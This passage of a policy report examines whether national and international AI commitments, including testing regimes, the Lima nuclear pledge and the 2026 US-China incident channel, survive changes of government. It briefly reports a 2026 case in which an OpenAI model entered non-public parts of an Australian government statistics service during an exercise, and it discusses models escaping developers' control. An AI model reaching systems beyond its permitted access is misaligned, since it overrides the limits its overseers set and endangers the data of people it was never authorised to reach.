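| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations, until Commerce set other criteria | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| Who draws the line | Commerce Secretary | Director of the National Security Agency |
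| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
| Permission needed for release | No | No, and the order rules out using it to create such a requirement |

Trump's order is weaker than Biden's in most respects, since a company can refuse, but it is more ambitious in one. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests, while Trump's asks them to give the government the model itself to examine. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a sharp change of course. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before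 deployment. For the United States, it was closer to a return to earlier practice, because the AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements had already given the government early access to some models.

Outsiders know little about how the testing works. The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy about the cyber benchmarks is understandable, since they could help attackers, but it also means that a later president could stop the testing without announcing it, and neither American voters nor a foreign partner would be likely to notice.

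A public pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Five of the six had also signed the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House collected in 2023, which included testing by outside experts. Those five had agreed to keep the 2023 commitments until regulation covered the same ground. Regulation never did, so the two sets of promises now overlap.

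Enforcement under the 2026 voluntary accord is no stronger than it was in 2023. Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). About 20 months earlier, his administration had dismissed the members of the board that Biden's order created.

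On 3 December the president's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies that miss a deadline face no penalty beyond embarrassment. They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

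Neither the compulsory federal reports nor the federal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations has come back, but state legislatures have imposed some similar requirements. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A president cannot revoke a state statute, but a December 2025 order from Trump directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

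## Changes of government in Britain, Canada and South Korea

Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI order, so the American case offers little evidence about the effects of turnover when nobody has promised a reversal. Britain, Canada and South Korea all changed leaders between July 2024 and June 2025, and none of the new leaders had campaigned against the AI policy they inherited. A different party took power in Britain and South Korea, while Canada replaced one Liberal prime minister with another.

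### Britain's institute survives two prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The institute was an office inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was not created by an Act of Parliament, so the Labour government that took office in July 2024 could have closed it without a vote.

Labour kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own. DSIT (2025) called this a "reset". Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

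The testing continued under Labour. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), a Labour minister said that the institute had tested over 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Harper, a Conservative, praised the institute as something "which we set up and the current Government have retained". He added that Labour had also kept Matt Clifford, an adviser Sunak had brought in. Both parties can take credit for the institute, so neither gains much by closing it.

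Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Labour stayed in power, but the change disrupted the government bodies responsible for AI policy more than the 2024 election had. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), Burnham divided DSIT's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that Burnham also scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme, whose original, compulsory version he had opposed.

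The institute's main weakness is its reliance on American companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) said that Britain had been working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even if Britain remained committed to testing new models, it could be unable to do so if American companies stopped cooperating.

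### A supercomputer cancelled and revived

In October 2023, the University of Edinburgh announced that it would host Britain's first exascale computer, a machine that can perform at least $10^{18}$ calculations a second. On 2 August 2024, four weeks after taking office, Labour withdrew both the £800 million for the computer and a related £500 million fund, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024). The university had already spent £31 million on a new wing to house the machine, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*.

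Labour had no objection to supercomputers. According to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025), the government explained that the Conservatives had never properly allocated the money. If so, Sunak's government took credit for the announcement and left its successor to find the funds. A successor in that position can blame the last government for the broken promise and probably bears little of the audience cost.

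In June 2025, the government revived the project with up to £750 million, and the empty wing in Edinburgh probably helped the university's case. DSIT's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* (2025) also included a promise to expand the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030.

EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, reported in *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) that construction began in June 2026. It expected the site to be ready "next autumn", presumably in 2027. The original machine was due to start operating in 2025. A researcher would have recorded the promise as broken in late 2024 and may record it as kept in 2028, but British scientists will have waited at least two extra years.

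### The law Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of companies developing the most powerful models, according to the law firm Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*. Two weeks after the election, Labour used softer wording in *The King's Speech 2024*, which set out its plans for legislation, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that the government had not proposed a specific law.

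No such law followed. In December 2025 the technology secretary told lawmakers not to expect a general AI bill in the next session (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). In the June 2026 debate, Harper asked why the government had dropped its promise. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand their own sectors best.

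That was just as true in 2024, when Labour made the promise. Levy and colleagues had found that citing new information is an effective excuse, but Lloyd cited none. Her approach was also close to the one Labour had inherited. In January 2026, Labour wrote to 19 regulators asking for their plans on AI, much as the Conservatives had done two years earlier.

The promise therefore failed under the government that made it, before Burnham took over, which is the risk called $h$ in the repeated-game model.

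Burnham's ministers have since sent mixed signals. In September 2026 the government refused to support a Labour MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI but left room for narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes Narayan as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in the article called this an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit.

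Days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly, as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers would set the details in later regulations, so even if Smith is right, a future government could leave the power unused.

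On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry is that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American systems if Britain set up a new regulator.

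If they are right, the law that a British government would normally pass to make its successors keep testing AI might instead end the testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, judged the risks differently. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents, and lists the lack of legal powers of access among ten gaps in British policy. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, says that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Nobody knows whether an American company would give up British customers to avoid a test, because Britain has never required one.

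### Canada drops the bill and keeps the money

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a wider bill on privacy. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The Conservatives voted against the bill, and many outside experts thought it left too much for ministers to decide later.

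The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign. At his request, the Governor General prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and killed the government's unfinished bills.

Mark Carney, from the same party as Trudeau, succeeded him in March, won an election in April and could have reintroduced the bill. Instead, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and ruled out reviving the old bill wholesale. The bill had never become law, so the new government did not have to repeal anything to drop the country's main proposal for AI regulation.

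The government had also published a voluntary code in September 2023. Companies that signed it promised to test their generative AI systems and manage the risks until the Act took effect. Without the Act, the code has no end date, and it still has no penalties.

Carney continued Trudeau's spending on AI. In its April 2024 budget, Trudeau's government had set aside C$2 billion for AI computing and C$50 million for a safety institute, which opened that November. Carney's government kept the institute. Its first budget, in November 2025, promised C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, of which C$800 million came from money Trudeau's government had already set aside. As in the United States, the new leader kept the policies that sped up AI but not the main restraint on it, although in Canada both leaders belonged to the same party.

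### South Korea passes a law in the middle of a crisis

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. It had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol 12 days earlier for declaring martial law, and it impeached the acting president the day after the vote on the Act. Despite this upheaval, 260 of the 264 members present voted for the Act.

The Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell users when content comes from generative AI and take extra care with high-impact uses such as medical devices. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risks. The Act also provides a legal basis for the country's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024.

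Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidential election in June 2025, and the Act came into force on schedule on 22 January 2026. Lee's election was a coalition change, but his party already had a majority in the Assembly when the Act passed, and had voted for it. As when Scholz succeeded Merkel, the change in who held power was smaller than the change of party suggests.

Lee's government still had a good deal of control over how strict the law would be, because the Act left many details to a presidential decree that his officials wrote. They applied the safety duties to models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order, and suspended fines for at least a year. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is very little for a company that can afford to train such a model. The Act may have survived partly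 because companies can comply with it at so little cost.

Yoon's plan for a national AI computing centre also continued under Lee. No company bid in either of two rounds in May and June 2025. Lee's government then reduced the public stake and relaxed other terms, and a group led by Samsung SDS bid that October. The original terms had deterred bidders before Lee could have changed them, so the delay had little to do with turnover.

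### The European Union delays its own law

The European Union's AI Act has a stronger legal form than any of these commitments. It is a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and changing it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments. It took effect in stages from August 2024, and its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to apply in August 2026.

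In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules. It argued that companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late. Industry was also pressing it to simplify EU law. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

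The rest of the Act has moved ahead. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026.

The same Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, had proposed both the Act and the delay, but by the time of the delay voters had elected a more right-wing Parliament, in June 2024, and several member states had changed governments. The Act's legal form slowed the change but didn't prevent it. The Commission needed about six months to get a deal on the delay, and everyone affected could follow the debate, whereas Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day.

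### Comparing the cases

| Commitment | Coalition change | Legal form | Support across parties | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | Yes | Office in a department | Yes | Kept, renamed and moved |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Yes | Spending announcement | For the aim, but no agreed funding | Cancelled, then revived after ten months |
| British law on frontier AI | No | Manifesto and King's Speech | Unclear | Dropped by the government that promised it |
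| Canadian AI and Data Act | No | Unpassed bill | No | Died and did not return |
| Canadian safety institute and computing | No | Budget | Not tested | Kept, with some money re-announced |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | Yes | Statute | Almost unanimous | In force, with fines suspended |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Partial | EU regulation | Broad majority | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |

A change of coalition is a poor predictor of what happened to these commitments. Britain's institute and South Korea's law both survived one, while Canada's bill ended under a new leader of the same party. Legal status is a somewhat better predictor, since the two commitments that failed completely had never become law. But Britain's institute survived without a statute, and the EU delayed rules that were already law.

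Cross-party support is the explanation that best fits these cases, though some of the evidence for it is circular. Harper praised the British institute two years after Labour decided to keep it, so its survival may partly explain his praise. South Korea's vote is better evidence because it came before the presidency changed hands, though the law may have won broad support simply because it demands so little.

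The cases also suggest that commitments are easiest to abandon before they start to operate. Labour kept an institute that was already testing models but cancelled a computer that had not yet been built. The EU kept its existing bans and postponed rules that did not yet apply. South Korea's Act is an exception, since it was kept through a change of president between its approval and its start date.

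Three countries are too few to settle any of this. Only two of them had a coalition change, and if such a change had a 40 per cent chance of ending a country's main AI commitment, both commitments would survive 36 per cent of the time. Counting each commitment separately adds less evidence than it seems to, because one decision can affect several commitments. Labour, for example, withdrew the money for the supercomputer and the related fund on the same day. By December 2026, Lee had been president for only 18 months, and South Korea had not yet fined anyone under the Act.

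## The United States' international AI pledges before and after January 2025

Britain, Canada and South Korea made most of their AI commitments to their own citizens. The United States has also made AI pledges to its main rival, China. Biden made one with Xi Jinping in November 2024, and Trump made two more with Xi in September and November 2026.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden met Xi in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. According to the White House, both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry reported this in almost the same words. The two governments published separate summaries and signed nothing, so Trump inherited the promise but there was no signed document for him to revoke.

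Neither side offered a way to verify the promise. Verification would require inspecting nuclear command systems, which are among either state's best-kept secrets. The wording also lets AI influence the decision. Software could filter the warnings that reach a president and recommend a response within minutes, as long as a human gave the order.

The Trump administration does not appear to have rejected or formally reaffirmed the Lima statement in its first 22 months. US law also supports the statement's commitment. A defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy is not an enforceable ban, but a president who ignored it would defy Congress as well as break a promise to China.

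The promise was also easy to keep. In the earlier condition for a successor to keep an inherited promise, $\varphi a\ge g'+m$, both terms on the right were probably close to zero. No president wants to hand the launch decision to a machine, and Trump had not campaigned against the Lima statement. The promise could have survived even if breaking it carried no audience cost, so it is poor evidence of how a president would treat an inherited promise that conflicted with his or her goals.

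### A channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in 2026, when they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the Washington meeting, negotiators held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to open a channel for AI incidents.

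The two governments used different names for the same agreement. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry merely "respects" the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

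The difference could affect what the agreement covers. If "super intelligence" means only the most advanced models, the American version of the promise might not cover an accident with an older model that runs part of a power grid, though China's version would.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they have not specified who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also describes a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the September agreement would require the United States to tell China about a case like this.

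Opening a channel is easy, but using it could be damaging, because a government that reports an escaped model also reveals how capable the model is and how badly its developer lost control. If a serious incident became public later, the other side would at least know that it had received no warning. But without an agreed definition of a serious incident, the government that kept quiet could reply that this one did not count.

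*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the channel cannot remain a verbal promise. It calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to work on such details in November.

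### Did the November dialogue take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a meeting by early December. When asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be held, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned only "technical level" conversations and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

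The White House had promised the next U.S.-China AI dialogue "by November", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Xinhua had promised it in November. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' own meeting or the technical conversations as the promised exchange.

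Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two governments kept the easiest part of the September agreement. If they did not, leadership turnover was not the cause, because both leaders who made the promise were still in office.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a role for humans in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the other two might not.

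China's foreign ministry was less specific. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry said Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The fullest public account of it seems to be an interview with a Treasury Secretary, who has no authority over the military.

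The understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it covers other military action as well as nuclear weapons. But it may require less, since Biden and Xi affirmed human *control* and Bessent spoke of human *involvement*. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the attack but has little control over it.

The Pentagon might not welcome a stricter version. Earlier in 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials replied that they had no plans for such weapons but would not let a supplier set the limits. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the Pentagon would accept limits set by the Treasury.

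### One pledge that survived, or a new one?

| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| Promise | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | Human involvement in major military action |
| American wording | White House summary | Fact sheet on "super intelligence" | Bessent's interview |
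| Chinese wording | Almost identical | Same substance, but "artificial intelligence" | Human control in general terms |
| Legal form | Separate summaries | Separate statements | Spoken understanding |
| Means of checking | None | None announced, though failures could come to light | None announced |

Trump seems to have made new pledges on AI dialogue with China rather than continuing Biden's. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent called the dialogue new and credited it to Trump's direction, although American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biden's National Security Council and State Department ran those talks, whereas Trump gave the subject to the Treasury and attached it to trade negotiations. If his administration were simply continuing Biden's work, it would probably have kept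 more of the same people and vocabulary.

The administration's silence about the Lima statement is weaker evidence that it did not feel bound, because Trump's officials rarely credit Biden even for policies they keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would mention the statement 20 per cent of the time if they felt bound by it and 5 per cent of the time if they did not. Someone who initially put the chance that they did not feel bound at 50 per cent should raise it only to 54 per cent after hearing nothing.

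The negotiating papers could settle whether the pledge Biden made to Xi in Lima survived the change of administration. If American officials started from its wording and asked China to extend it to other weapons, the pledge survived and grew. A joint text reaffirming it would also suggest that it survived. The strongest evidence would be that the Pentagon turned down a useful system after January 2025 because of the pledge, since that would show that it constrained people who had not made it.

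Whether the Lima pledge survived the 2025 change of president affects what China should expect in 2029. If it did, the Shenzhen understanding might outlast Trump too. If each president has to renew the promise, Chinese officials should plan for a gap after every change of government. The last gap in formal AI talks ran from May 2024 to September 2026. Eight of those 28 months came before Biden left office, so turnover was not the only reason for the gap.

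Trump's arrangement may be more fragile than Biden's was. Bessent says the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines US–China relations, and Trump has to leave office in January 2029. The AI dialogue is also linked to trade, and could easily stop if the trade talks broke down. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

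The same article reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The memorandum would probably be more durable than the AI pledges, because it would be written down and many of the officers who used it would keep their jobs after an election.

### Declarations and one treaty

Before 2025, the United States also joined, and often led, efforts to write AI principles with many other countries. It does not appear to have formally withdrawn from any of the resulting texts.

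| Text | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | No withdrawal, little mention |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Wrote it and recruited supporters | No announced withdrawal, little visible activity |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Signed | No withdrawal, little mention |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Hosted its first meeting | Stayed, under a new name |
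| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Signed | No ratification |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Not yet written | Refused to sign |
| A Coruña statement on military AI (2026) | Endorsed a similar text in 2024 | Refused to sign |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Not yet written | Endorsed |

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed it, but they promised little beyond identifying shared risks and developing policies in response. The declaration has survived mostly because it is almost impossible to violate. The United States could issue or revoke Executive Order 14110 without breaking its promise.

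Three weeks after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, which China and about 60 others supported. A year later, both countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China and more than 80 others. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, so the administration evidently objects only to multilateral texts that might lead to rules.

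The network of safety institutes also continued its technical work. In December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain took over as coordinator. The American institute likewise changed its name but kept its technical work.

### Military AI and the European convention

The State Department launched the political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and 58 countries had endorsed it by late 2024. Under it, governments should review weapons for compliance with the law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China never joined. The first version also included human control over nuclear decisions, but the State Department removed that passage from the declaration for allies before publishing the final text in November 2023. Biden made the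 same promise to China a year later.

The effect of the change of president is easier to see in a separate series of summits on military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a text that included human control over nuclear decisions, and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a written statement that humans remain responsible for AI weapons. The United States and China both declined to endorse it, nine months before Bessent announced an unwritten understanding about human responsibility.

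The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among these texts. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but lets each government decide how to apply these duties to private companies. The Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The treaty's main duties do not bind the United States until it ratifies. Under customary law, a signatory's only duty before ratification is to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by announcing that it will not join.

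Trump had made no such announcement by early 2026. In January of that year he ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the Council of Europe's commission on constitutional law, but the AI convention was not on the list. The omission looks more like neglect than support. Biden had chosen the strongest legal form available but left office before the commitment could take effect, so Trump had nothing to repeal.

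### American opposition to global rules

The clearest change has come at the United Nations. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. This shift after the coalition change is consistent with the earlier data on UN voting.

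Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. In September he had agreed to the alert channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

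This position has at least been steady. Other governments can be fairly sure that Trump will reject binding global rules and may accept a bilateral channel or a voluntary text. They cannot infer from his term whether the next president will want to reconsider that position.

### How China and American allies see these promises

Chinese commentary on the 2026 talks mostly concerns vague promises rather than elections. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy between the leaders mattered, but that contacts between lower-level officials suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But Chinese universities and state media seldom contradict the government's line on a summit,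 so their optimism is weak evidence of what officials privately expect.

Yuyuan Tantian comes closest to planning around an unreliable federal government. It quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that cooperation might move slowly in Washington but California could go first and build trust. California cannot make a treaty with China by itself, but its AI laws do not lapse when a new president takes office.

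American specialists are cautious too. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the channels announced in May uncertain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, thinks cooperation could begin with non-sensitive technical information, though distrust between the governments might prevent even that.

Allies worry more about depending on American technology than about the United States breaking its declarations. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and giant computing companies. France and Germany had held a summit on Europe's digital sovereignty two months earlier. Delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that uncertainty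 about US-European relations had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

These remarks reflect disputes over tariffs and territory as well as AI, so they do not measure trust in American AI promises alone. But in each case, allies are responding similarly, by trying to depend less on those promises. That would also give them less influence over whether a future president keeps them.

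### One leader does not guarantee a kept promise

China has had no change of leader in the period compared, but not all of Xi's promises have lasted. In 2015, alongside Barack Obama at the White House, he said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had put missiles there, which it called defensive. This illustrates $h$, the risk that an incumbent reverses his own commitment, which a low chance of turnover does not reduce.

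Xi's government has also suspended contacts meant to prevent accidents. It cut off several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and restored them more than a year later. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. China blamed American conduct each time, and a future AI dispute would probably give it similar grounds.

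An incident channel is especially vulnerable to this habit because governments need it most when relations are worst. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

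## Proposals for AI commitments that outlast the government that made them

A new American president could drop the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding and face almost no consequences. Researchers and legislators have proposed firmer commitments, which would either deter a successor from reversing them or make reversal impossible. Any of these would face a hard test under a president who campaigned against the commitment, wanted to end it in the first month and had a friendly Congress.

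### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can make a promise more believable if it gives something up to make the promise or would lose something by breaking it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of these costly signals to AI. The last column of the table, added for this report, gives what each would mean for a successor.

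| Signal | When the government pays | AI example | Hold on a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test models | Depends on how much blame the successor gets |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Testing facilities | None from the money, some from the buildings |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued verification, accounting for chips in data centres | Weak, since the successor can stop paying |
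| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some by its later conduct | Investment in more interpretable models | The successor loses whatever is still to be recovered |

A president who spends a billion dollars on laboratories for testing AI shows a real interest in testing. The successor cannot recover that money whether the laboratories close or stay open, so the spending itself is no reason to continue. Having the laboratories might be a reason, though, because they make further testing cheaper.

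A new government can cut the verification budget in its first year, even though instalment costs like this one are supposed to fall on a government whatever it does. Such costs therefore do little to constrain a successor, but they do give rivals useful information. The government in office makes each payment, so a rival learns something about every new president within a year or two from whether it keeps paying.

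*Demonstrating Restraint* works out how much turnover State B, the rival in its signalling model, could tolerate before it attacked first. Let $c$ be B's cost of attacking, $p$ the chance that an aggressive government replaces a restrained one in State A, and $V_B$ B's loss if that government then uses its lead in AI against B. B waits only if

$$p\le\frac{c}{V_B}.$$

If a war would harm B by 10 units and losing its sovereignty would harm it by 100, B attacks once it puts the chance of an aggressive successor above 10 per cent.

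This formula assumes that an aggressive successor would abuse the lead. In the same paper's model of tied hands, however, even an aggressive government holds back if the penalty for abuse is at least as large as the gain. A large enough penalty would therefore restrain any president, as long as it fell on whoever was in office. Audience costs may not meet that condition.

The earlier condition for a successor to keep an inherited promise can include a penalty of this kind. If $D$ is what the successor would forfeit by leaving, the promise survives if

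$$\varphi a+D\ge g'+m.$$

With the earlier figures ($a = 16$, $g' = 5$ and $m = 6$), a successor who bore a quarter of the audience cost would keep the promise only if $D$ were worth at least 7 points of approval.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

One way to create $D$ is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the government keeps its promise. The repayment date matters because if the United States got its deposit back in 2028, a president who took office in 2029 would have nothing to lose by breaking the promise. An aggressive government could also keep the promise until the last payment arrived and break it the next day.

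*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States place AI chips in escrow as collateral for its promise, because it could leave them there indefinitely and still use them. The chips would be housed in a country over which the United States had little control, and it would run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

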